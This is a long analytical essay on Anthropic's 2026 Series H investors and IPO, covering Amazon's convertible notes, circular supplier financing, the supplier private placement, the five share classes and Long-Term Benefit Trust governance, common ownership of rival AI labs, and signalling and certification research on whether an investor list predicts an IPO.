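Amazon's 1.936 billion shares were 14.6% of the 13.22 billion outstanding, but would be 12% of 16.1 billion. The widest count in the prospectus, which includes employees' options and unvested shares as well as Amazon's unconverted notes, is about 18.1 billion. Without those notes, the count is 16.6 billion and Amazon holds 11.7%, so the 12% cap probably uses a count close to this one.

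A late change to the offering supports this. When Anthropic decided to sell more shares, the expected total outstanding rose from 13.09 billion shares to 13.22 billion. Amazon's expected holding rose from 1.92 billion shares (Liverance, 2026, *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion at the IPO*) to 1.936 billion. That increase of about 16 million is roughly 12% of the 130 million shares added to the total, which is what would happen if Amazon's notes converted until it held 12% of a total that included the new shares.

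The cap delays Amazon's conversion without reducing the notes' value. The notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Those prices match the split-adjusted prices of the low-priced Series H sub-series, which is strong evidence that those shares were Amazon's. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the IPO. The rest became rollover notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

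Anthropic would repay any notes still unconverted at maturity in cash. Amazon has no reason to let that happen while it can waive the cap, because it would receive about $5 billion instead of shares worth about $128 billion at the IPO price. Converting all the notes would raise its stake to 23.6%, a better measure of its economic interest than 14.6%. The new shares would be Class N, which carry no ordinary votes.

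Most of Amazon's stake comes from its early loans. At the main round prices, it bought about 278 million shares in its two 2026 purchases, or 8% of the 3.48 billion it would own after full conversion. If Google did invest $10 billion in Series H, most of its shares also came from older investments, about 1.1 billion of 1.77 billion, for which it paid roughly $3 billion. The size of these stakes is therefore weak evidence of what either company thought Anthropic was worth in May.

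### Where Amazon's money went

Amazon's Series H purchase shows how supplier financing can become circular. Amazon paid Anthropic $5 billion for shares. Anthropic had already promised to spend at least $110 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. If spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year, so Amazon would receive as much as it invested in less than six months. Amazon records the payments as sales, and Liverance estimated that they would equal about 6% of AWS's current annual run rate.

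Series H also raised the value of the Anthropic shares Amazon already owned. Amazon reported upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion to its preferred stock holdings in the second quarter, which it attributed to "observable changes in price related to Anthropic's fundings". Amazon held about 1.56 billion shares before buying into Series H, and the share price rose by $32.99 between the two rounds, which implies a similar gain of about $51 billion.

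Those adjustments made up nearly all of Amazon's other income for the quarter. Amazon could have recorded them without investing in Series H, because the new price would have raised the value of its older shares.

Amazon recorded the gain on its Anthropic convertible notes separately from profit. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, and its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on the same day. The two companies use different methods, but the $15.7 billion gap is a reason to treat either figure as a rough estimate until Amazon sells.

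### The argument about circular financing

Critics argue that these arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money with the supplier, and both report growth. Investors see the growth and pay more for the customer's shares, which raises the value of the supplier's stake. If outside investors then lose interest, the supplier can lose its sales and the value of its stake at the same time. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, and took heavy losses when many of those customers failed.

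Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is more like those loans than Amazon's share purchases are. Anthropic leases computing equipment from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes instead of cash. Rijo reported that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion for every $1 billion of rent paid this way. Broadcom therefore takes the risk that Anthropic cannot pay, and no outside investor has to agree to the price.

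Anthropic's accounts suggest that it had not depended heavily on such financing by mid-2026. Zinner reported that it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later. On 30 June it held about 93% of the capital it had raised, so most of the suppliers' money was unspent and customers had paid for most of the computing.

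That could change as the bills grow. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years, even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. It pays only as they deliver that capacity. Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Amazon and Google have invested a combined $51 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $25 billion more under certain conditions. Even the full $76 billion would cover only about a third of the $231 billion that Anthropic must pay them. Customers or other investors must provide the rest, so circular financing could make Anthropic look healthier for a while but could not support it for long.

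### Whether supplier money is evidence of value

A supplier might overpay for a customer's shares to win or keep its business. If Amazon earned a 30% profit on the $110 billion contract, it would make $33 billion, so it could lose its entire $18 billion investment and still make money overall. On this view, the cloud companies' $15 billion in Series H is almost no evidence that Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

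The example assumes that Amazon needed to invest to win the contract, but other suppliers did not. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary and about $11.6 billion with the cloud company Akamai, neither of which was on the Series H investor list. The SpaceX deal is easier to leave, since either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Still, these contracts show that Anthropic could buy computing at very large scale without selling shares to the supplier.

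Investors other than the cloud companies supplied at least $44.5 billion, and most of them had no computing to sell. They paid the same price as the cloud companies, $589.01 a share before the split. The cloud companies had committed their money before the round, so they probably accepted the price that the lead investors had negotiated.

This answers the charge that suppliers inflated the price, but it does not show that the price was right. The outside funds also relied on the suppliers, because Anthropic needed their chips and data centres to meet customer demand. Many of the funds already owned Anthropic shares, and some managers, such as Fidelity and Capital Group, have large holdings in Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

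Amazon and Google could see how much capacity Anthropic used and what many of its customers bought, which the funds may not have known. Their decision to build data centres for Anthropic over seven to ten years is good evidence that they expected it to survive and grow, but much weaker evidence for any particular share price.

### Chip makers in Series H and at the IPO

The three chip makers in Series H, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, all make high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data quickly. They are the only companies that make it on a large scale, and Anthropic listed its dependence on them as a risk in its prospectus.

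Memory makers sell mainly to companies that design processors, so Anthropic is usually their customer's customer. A stake may help them learn what AI developers will need before they spend billions on new factories. For Anthropic, good relations with all three could matter more than their money. Anthropic did not publish how much each invested, but together they probably put in much less than the cloud companies' $15 billion. If both groups' money bought non-voting H-2 shares, the memory makers invested at most about $3.2 billion.

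Anthropic raised far more from suppliers in November, when seven of them bought $26 billion of Class N shares at the $83 IPO price. They bought the shares in a private placement, a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering.

| Buyer | What it supplies | Amount | Earlier investment or commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Cloud capacity and AI chips | $10.0 billion | Option in its March 2026 agreement |
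| Nvidia | AI processors | $10.0 billion | Up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025 |
| AMD | AI processors | $2.5 billion | Up to $5 billion agreed in July 2026 |
| Broadcom | Leased computing equipment | $1.0 billion | Up to $42 billion of notes for rent |
| Micron | Memory | $1.0 billion | Series H |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | $1.0 billion | Up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025 |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $0.5 billion | |

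Micron is the only company that Anthropic named in both the Series H and placement lists, though Google probably took part in both. Samsung, SK hynix and Amazon did not join the placement. Unlike Series H, the placement included the companies that design and manufacture AI processors.

At least $12.5 billion of the $26 billion fulfilled earlier commitments by Google and AMD. Some of Nvidia's money may also have fulfilled an earlier commitment. But Anthropic had already counted part of Nvidia's and Microsoft's November 2025 commitments in Series G, so it is unclear how much of Nvidia's $10 billion was new.

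Each of the seven buyers agreed to invest a fixed sum at whatever price the IPO produced. Anthropic set the price at $83, above the $74 midpoint of its proposed range, so they received 313 million shares in total instead of 351 million. Their purchase is therefore poor evidence that $83 was a sensible price.

The placement saved Anthropic about $176 million in underwriting fees. The buyers did not sign a lock-up agreement, but the shares were unregistered, which limits how soon they can resell them to the public.

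### Blackstone and Brookfield

Blackstone and Brookfield manage money for pension funds, insurers and other large investors. Both have large holdings in the infrastructure AI developers need to run their models. Blackstone owns the data-centre operators QTS and AirTrunk, while Brookfield owns data centres and is one of the world's largest owners of renewable power plants. Blackstone had also invested in Series G, while Brookfield first appeared on an Anthropic investor list in May. Anthropic did not publish the size of either stake.

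Blackstone's lending may involve more money than its shares. The newsletter Augment Pulse reported that Blackstone and Apollo, another investment manager, had been arranging about $36 billion of debt to finance Google chips for Anthropic. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. In another instalment of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors described what appears to be the same company as having about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom.

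A lender in such a deal needs Anthropic to keep paying rent, but gains nothing extra if Anthropic's shares double in value. The guarantee suggests that these lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic could not pay.

Infrastructure managers therefore have a reason to want an IPO other than selling their shares. The offering and the placement raised $119.5 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic, which made the company a safer tenant and borrower. Published quarterly accounts also make the company easier for lenders to assess. But Blackstone and Brookfield could expect to profit from building and financing data centres even if Anthropic stayed private, so their investment in May was weak evidence that an IPO was close.

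### AMP PBC and Situational Awareness LP

Anjney Midha, a former general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, runs AMP PBC, which invests in AI companies and helps them obtain computing capacity. Like Anthropic, AMP is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. AMP had already invested in Series G.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP. He founded it after publishing *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays arguing that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. The fund invests in companies he expects to benefit from rapid AI progress, including suppliers of chips and electricity.

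Anthropic did not disclose how much either firm invested. The firms' specialist knowledge may have helped them judge its technology, but both exist to invest in AI, so they were likely to want shares in a leading developer at almost any stage. Situational Awareness is more interesting as a possible sign of an IPO, because it was a new investor and mainly buys listed shares. Even so, an investor who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years could have bought Anthropic shares in May without caring whether it went public in 2026 or 2028.

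## How much control the investors obtained

The Series H investors obtained very little formal power over Anthropic. In May, all holders of voting preferred stock, old and new, could together elect one of its seven directors. That right ended at the IPO, and control now lies mainly with the seven co-founders and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

### The five share classes

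Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only Class A to the public. The table draws on the cover of the S-1 and on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The "general vote" covers most matters stockholders vote on, including the election of three directors.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits and assets |
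| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders, co-founders, other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
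| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

Funds with voting preferred stock would normally have received Class A shares when that stock converted, but those shares give their holders little influence. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that buyers of Class A stock would usually be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote.

A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose their place in that company by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another serious cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder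 LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing.

### The votes of a 1% holder

Suppose a fund owns only Class A shares, equal to 1% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. The final prospectus lists 13.22 billion shares after the offering and the private placement, and the underwriters' extra 147 million bring the total to about 13.37 billion. The fund would own about 134 million shares, worth $11 billion at the IPO price.

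Its voting power depends on how many of the other shares are Class A. Amazon and Google own about 3.7 billion Class N shares between them, and the other six buyers in the November placement received about 193 million. Subtracting these leaves at most 9.47 billion Class A shares, which gives:

*share of the general vote = 49.9% × 134 million ÷ 9.47 billion ≈ 0.7%*

The true figure is slightly higher because other partners also own Class N shares. Anthropic put another 847 million of these shares into its Public Benefit Fund, which it set up to support charities and its mission. If those shares count as outstanding, the figure is almost 0.8%.

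The fund's share of the vote is smaller than its 1% economic stake because of the Class F share, but more than half that stake because the Class N holders cannot vote. If four founders agree, they win any simple majority vote regardless of how the fund votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and the fund's votes then count for about 1.4% of the total.

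The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together with the Class F share, these give them about 59% of the general vote. Without the Class F share they would have about 18%, which is why The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described their voice as limited in that case. Even then, no single hedge fund or venture firm could have outvoted them, because none owned 5% of Anthropic, but a large group of shareholders could have.

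### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's four seats are a majority of the board, so the founders cannot control Anthropic through the general vote alone. Shareholders have no say in who succeeds the trustees. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the IPO. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

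The trust does not fully control one of the four seats that make up its board majority. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

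The trust cannot be sure of a board majority without the employees' support. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which is a little too strong if employees can only block a candidate. Blocking a candidate would leave the trust and the founders with three directors each, and the trust could propose someone else.

Mowshowitz also described the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its current members have more experience in public policy, national security and science than in the technical study of AI risks. It is hard to predict how they would respond to a conflict between safety and profit, since they have not publicly overruled management in one.

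Outside investors would gain some power if the Class F share disappeared, because the Class A holders would then decide the general vote. The trust would still elect most of the board, though. Anthropic would also divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, so investors could replace only some of them each year.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. At an ordinary company, directors who knowingly gave up profit for the public's sake would be easier to challenge in court.

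The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, so a board could favour growth or safety and defend either choice. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a listed company they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the stock, whichever is less. Any fund on the May list could meet that test, but someone without shares could not sue to enforce the duty, even if an AI model had harmed them.

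### Control in May

The Class F share did not exist when the Series H investors invested. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes how directors were elected under the company's charter before the IPO. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Voting preferred holders elected one, and the trust elected four. The post dates from October, but Zinner traces the trust's right to four seats back to February, so the split was probably the same in May.

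The preferred holders' director was Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital. Spark is an earlier investor that Anthropic did not name in May, so none of the four leads had a partner on the board. Under the October charter, Razavi's main special power was to approve certain kinds of new shares, such as those for a new employee option plan. If Anthropic issued them without her approval, provisions protecting existing investors from dilution took effect.

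Earlier versions of the charter had gone further. For some decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61% of its directors or the preferred holders' director. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have approved such a decision alone. Because the one extra vote they needed could come from either Amodei or Razavi, investors had some influence but no veto.

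The trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one for much of 2026. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. That left three directors from the trust and three from stockholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

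Outsiders knew little about these arrangements when the round closed. Before the S-1 appeared, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but expected to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 afterwards. It could not tell whether the founders would have special votes or whether the trust would keep its role. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to give the founders extra votes to help insulate them from shareholder pressure. The trust's rules were still secret on 22 October, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

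Investors may have learned more in private. A Delaware company generally needs a stockholder vote to change its charter, so holders of enough shares must have accepted the Class F share. Those holders would have included founders and employees, so the vote is only weak evidence of what the funds wanted.

### Rights that came from contracts

Private investors usually get some rights by contract instead of through their votes. An investors' rights agreement commonly gives large holders regular financial accounts, the right to buy into later rounds, and registration rights, which let them require the company to register their shares for public sale. It may also list decisions that need the consent of a director the investors chose. loops thought Anthropic's agreement probably gave Razavi some powers of this kind.

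Most such rights end at an IPO. Public reports replace the private accounts, and consent rights end because public shareholders would not want an earlier investor to hold a veto. Registration rights, which help an investor sell its shares, usually survive. Rijo reported that Anthropic filed its agreement with the S-1, which suggests that at least these rights continued. They give an investor no influence over how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

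The suppliers' contracts lasted beyond the IPO and have more force. Google can postpone its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and the interest on new Broadcom notes rises from 9% to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a missed revenue target would have an automatic cost, whereas a fund that disliked Anthropic's strategy could do little but complain or sell.

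### Whether investors push Anthropic toward growth

Investors with little formal control can still put pressure on a company that keeps needing money. Zinner put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic could easily cover that first year, because it had $131.7 billion in June and kept about $117 billion more from the IPO and the placement.

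Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The commitments equal more than 13 years of sales at that rate, so Anthropic must sell much more, raise more money or renegotiate. If it slowed down for safety reasons and investors expected its revenue to suffer, it would have to sell new shares at a lower price. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the IPO to put increasing pressure on the company's governance.

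The share price also affects the people who do have votes. At $83 a share, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to seek a higher price, but a higher price means more money for the causes they support. The Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Employees, many of them paid partly in stock, may have the final say on one of the trust's directors.

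Anthropic may already be tailoring what it says to suit investors. Bilanz reported that its executives emphasised fast-growing sales and technology when they met public-market investors before the IPO. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in its S-1, and that it played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company with no outside investors would have had less reason to write that way. But an S-1 is a legal document for selling shares, so its tone is weak evidence of how the company will behave.

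There is also evidence against strong investor pressure. Anthropic told buyers in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its business and the value of their shares. It wrote that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, and it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The restricted release is the better example of a sacrifice. Anthropic said it avoided image and video models to save computing capacity for its research and safety priorities, and a company short of capacity might make the same choice for commercial reasons.

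Investors also accepted a direct cost. Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion at the Series H valuation, into the Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, examined that condition in detail. Investors who cared only about their own stakes might have opposed the plan, though a reputation for public benefit could also help the company attract staff and customers.

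In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Anthropic nevertheless priced its shares above the top of its $70 to $78 range. The price doesn't show how large any discount was, but the public benefit status clearly did not keep buyers away.

Weak shareholder rights are also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns help explain why investors tolerate the structure, though it may not have caused them, because strong companies find it easier to demand special voting rights.

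Much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from competition and would exist whoever owned the shares. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it would slow development only if the whole industry did. Investors add to this pressure mainly by making very large computing contracts possible, which Anthropic then needs high revenue to pay for.

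The Series H investors had limited leverage. They had already paid, and in May others were waiting to take their place. Threatening to sit out the next round would have mattered only if many of them did so together, and after the IPO Anthropic could also raise money from public shareholders.

### Stakes in rival AI companies

Many of these investors also own stakes in Anthropic's competitors. MGX, Sequoia and Capital Group have all invested in OpenAI, and MGX also owns a stake in xAI. Press reports from 2025 named Altimeter, Coatue and Dragoneer as OpenAI investors, and Greenoaks as the lead investor in Safe Superintelligence, a smaller AI developer. All four Series H leads had therefore backed at least one rival. In June, Fidelity's Contrafund had more than 20 times as much money in SpaceX, which owns xAI, as in Anthropic.

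Economists call this common ownership. When one company wins customers from a competitor, an investor in both loses on one holding some of what it gains on the other, so it may prefer them to compete less. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that US airline ticket prices were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

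The finding remains disputed. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found no effect from the overlapping ownership itself and attributed the earlier result to the airlines' market shares, which were part of the ownership measure.

A study of drug startups is closer to Anthropic's situation. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023) that venture firms with stakes in competing startups held back projects and withheld funding at the one that lagged. If AI investors did the same, they might reduce duplicated spending and slow the race between developers, or they might withhold funding from a more cautious company because it had fallen behind.

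Venture firms can do this at a young startup because they often sit on its board and the startup depends on them for its next funding round. At Anthropic they shared one board seat in May and had none right after the IPO. Common owners could still affect competition by deciding whom to fund, but so far they have mostly financed several rivals at once. That gives each developer more money to spend on computing, which is more likely to speed up the race than to slow it.

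## Whether an investor list carries information about an IPO

Twelve of the 28 investment firms that Anthropic named in May had also invested in OpenAI two months earlier. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI was still private in December. The two companies shared these investors but had different outcomes, which is a reason to doubt that an investor list can forecast an IPO.

An outsider might have concluded from the list that an IPO was near, that $965 billion was a fair price, or that demand for the shares would be strong at the IPO. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a fund that correctly expects an IPO can still overpay, and investors may compete for shares in a company that has no plans to list.

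### Signalling and certification

The economic theory of signalling began with Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, which considers employers who cannot tell able workers from less able ones. Suppose an able worker is worth $1 million more to an employer over a career, and a degree costs an able worker $400,000 in effort and money but a less able one $1.2 million. If employers pay the extra $1 million to anyone with a degree, only able workers gain by getting one. Employers can then identify able workers by their degrees, even if those workers learned nothing useful.

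A fund's purchase could reveal a coming IPO only if buying is a much worse deal for a fund that expects the company to stay private. That is more plausible for a hedge fund that faces frequent withdrawals than for GIC or Fidelity, which could wait. Counting the names on the list would overstate the evidence, because many of these firms could have bought the shares without expecting an IPO soon.

Hayne Leland and David Pyle applied signalling to company finance in 1977. An entrepreneur who keeps a large stake in one project gives up the safety of spreading money across many. This is worthwhile only if the project is likely to do well, so investors can judge the project partly by how much of it the entrepreneur keeps. The closest parallel in Series H is the decision by most of the investors, who already owned Anthropic shares, to buy more at a higher price. ICONIQ is the best example because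 Anthropic was reportedly its largest investment in any company. A large stake is evidence of what an investor thinks a company is worth, but it is a poor guide to when the company will list.

Certification is a related idea, in which a reputable third party vouches for a price. Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, set out three conditions that must hold before outsiders should believe it:

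- The investor has a reputation that it would lose by endorsing an overvalued company.
- This reputation is worth more than anything the investor could gain from a false endorsement.
- The endorsement is costly for the company to obtain, and costs more when outsiders know less about the company.

The Series H leads meet the reputation condition. Sequoia was one of the repeat investors in Megginson and Weiss's data, with nine IPOs between 1983 and 1987. It is less certain that the leads' reputations outweighed the possible gain from an inflated price, because they already owned Anthropic shares, which a high price made look more valuable. They could not sell straight away, though, which limited that gain.

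The cost condition fits Series H worst, because Anthropic gave up little to get the investors' endorsement. Venture investors in the 1980s owned 36.6% of a company on average before its IPO, and expected returns of 25% to more than 50% a year. The investors who paid full price in Series H received about 6.2% of Anthropic for $59.5 billion, on ordinary terms, and the company turned others away.

### How far a list should move an estimate

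Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies:

*odds of an IPO after seeing the list = odds before × (chance of such a list if an IPO is coming ÷ chance of such a list if it is not)*

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 private companies have each just raised a very large round, and 30 of them will go public within a year. Mutual fund managers, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds appear on the investor lists of 27 of those 30 companies and 42 of the other 70.

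Of the 69 companies with such a list, 27 will go public within a year, so seeing the list raises the chance of an IPO from 30% to 39%. The list is only 1.5 times as likely before an IPO as otherwise, because 90% of the companies that went public had these investors and so did 60% of those that stayed private. The 90% figure is not the chance of an IPO, because it leaves out the companies that stayed private.

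The absence of these investors would be more informative than their presence, because nearly every large private company has the same kinds of shareholder. Only three of the 31 companies without them go public, so the chance of an IPO would fall from 30% to about 10%.

The result also depends on what the outsider believed beforehand. The table adds a stronger ratio of 2.5 and a case in which an IPO already seemed likely.

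| Chance of an IPO before seeing the list | After, if the list is 1.5 times as likely before an IPO | After, if it is 2.5 times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 39% | 52% |
| 75% | 82% | 88% |

### Venture-backed IPOs in the 1980s

Megginson and Weiss tested certification on US companies that went public between January 1983 and September 1987. They paired 320 companies that had venture capital investors with 320 that did not, matching each pair by industry and, as closely as possible, by offering size. If venture investors vouch credibly for the price, buyers should need less of a discount, and the shares should rise less on the first day.

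The venture-backed companies' shares rose 7.1% on average on the first day, compared with 11.9% for the others. Their banks also charged less, 7.4% of the offer price instead of 8.2%. After all costs, including the discount to the first day's market price, the venture-backed companies kept $84 of every $100 of stock they sold, while the others kept $80. In a regression that accounted for offering size, company age and underwriters' market share, venture backing reduced the first-day rise by an estimated five percentage points or so. Together, these factors explained less than 6% of the variation between IPOs, so venture backing was a weak guide to any single offering.

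Megginson and Weiss's result relies heavily on how they matched the companies. When they instead compared the venture-backed companies with 991 companies without venture backing from all industries, the first-day rise was 7.6% for the 991, almost the same as for the venture-backed companies. They reasonably argued that the matched comparison was better because about half of the 991 were in industries where venture firms did not invest.

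Matching also does not rule out selection. Venture firms funded less than 1% of the proposals they received, so they may have picked companies whose shares were easier to price anyway. Megginson and Weiss acknowledged that they could not tell whether the companies in the comparison group had failed to get venture money or had never needed it.

Ljungqvist, in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists*, objected to using underpricing as the measure. Owners who sell only a small part of their company lose little from a low price, so they have less reason to bargain for a higher one. If a company sells shares worth 5% of its value at a 10% discount, the owners give up about 0.5% of the company's value, but if it sells 40%, they give up about 4%. Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Ljungqvist found that venture backing made no difference to how much wealth entrepreneurs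 lost. This is strong evidence against the idea that venture investors make an IPO price more credible.

Even if Megginson and Weiss are right, a small first-day rise shows only that the offer price was close to the market price that day. It doesn't prove that the price was fair, because the market can be wrong. The companies they studied were also much less well known than Anthropic and raised only $19.7 million on average. Venture investors often sat on those companies' boards, whereas none of the four Series H leads had a partner on Anthropic's board.

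The study contains a little evidence about timing. Venture-backed companies were 8.6 years old on average when they went public, and companies without venture backing were 12.2. But the study includes only companies that went public, so it cannot show how many companies with the same investors stayed private.

### Public-market investors before an IPO

The paper by Huang and colleagues is closer to Anthropic's case because it covers mutual funds, hedge funds and other institutions that mainly own listed shares. An earlier version, in Wang's *Three Essays on Financial Economics* (2019), also compares startups that went public with startups that did not. Its figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

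Of the startups with at least one such institution among their investors, 26.8% went public, about twice the 12.7% rate among the rest. Other companies bought about 40% of each group. By Bayes' rule, these percentages imply that such an institution was at most about 2.5 times as likely to have invested in a startup that went public as in one that did not.

Having institutional investors is limited evidence that a startup will soon go public. Nearly three quarters of the startups that had them did not go public. Institutions also tended to invest later, when a startup is more likely to go public whoever owns it. About 35% of them first invested at a late stage, compared with 26% of other investors, and 17% at an early stage, compared with 36%. The association between institutional investors and IPOs held after accounting for startup characteristics, industry, year and state, but the data cover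 IPOs at any time, not specifically within a year.

Most of the paper is about how IPOs are priced rather than when they happen. It examines 1,898 venture-backed IPOs from 1980 to 2015, including 202 in which an institution had invested in the company before the IPO. Shares in those 202 companies rose 3.4 percentage points less on the first day of trading than shares in the others, after allowing for factors such as company age, offering size and underwriter. That difference is modest compared with the average first-day rise of about 25% across the whole sample.

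Wang and co-authors did much more than Megginson and Weiss to deal with selection. They compared each company that had institutional investors with the five most similar companies that did not, using 11 characteristics, including the number of funding rounds, the money raised and the reputation of the lead venture firm. The effect remained about the same size.

The study also used the 2003 US mutual fund scandal, in which regulators accused several fund families of letting favoured clients trade at other savers' expense. Savers withdrew money from those families for up to three years. The families then invested in fewer startups, for reasons unrelated to the startups' quality, and the startups that were likely to lose such investors had larger first-day price rises. The test is clever but imperfect, because a fund family facing withdrawals may also buy fewer shares in the IPO itself, which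 could affect the price directly. The scandal also changed the chance of any particular investment by only about half a percentage point.

The paper found little support for certification, the idea that institutions vouch for a company's quality by investing in it. Institutions with a better record in the startup's industry did not have a larger effect, as they should have if they were vouching for quality. Companies with institutional investors also changed their proposed offer price as much before the IPO as others did. Among companies without venture backing, where an endorsement should have been at least as useful, mutual fund investment had no significant effect. The best-fitting explanation was that institutions made venture firms less dependent on well-known analysts.

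*How the "Big Three" Help Cause IPO Underpricing* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a paper that disputes the idea that large fund managers reduce underpricing and attributes part of it to BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity. Fidelity was on Anthropic's May list, and BlackRock funds were on the previous two.

The evidence on demand is more encouraging. Megginson and Weiss found that about three months after an IPO, institutions held shares equal to 42.3% of the offering in venture-backed companies, compared with 22.2% in companies without venture backing. In Wang's data, institutions that had invested before the IPO held larger stakes than those that bought during or after it, and the gap lasted for at least three years. A list of such investors is therefore a reasonable guide to who will own the shares later. It is less clear that they will buy many more at the IPO, since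 a fund that already has a large stake may not want to add to it.

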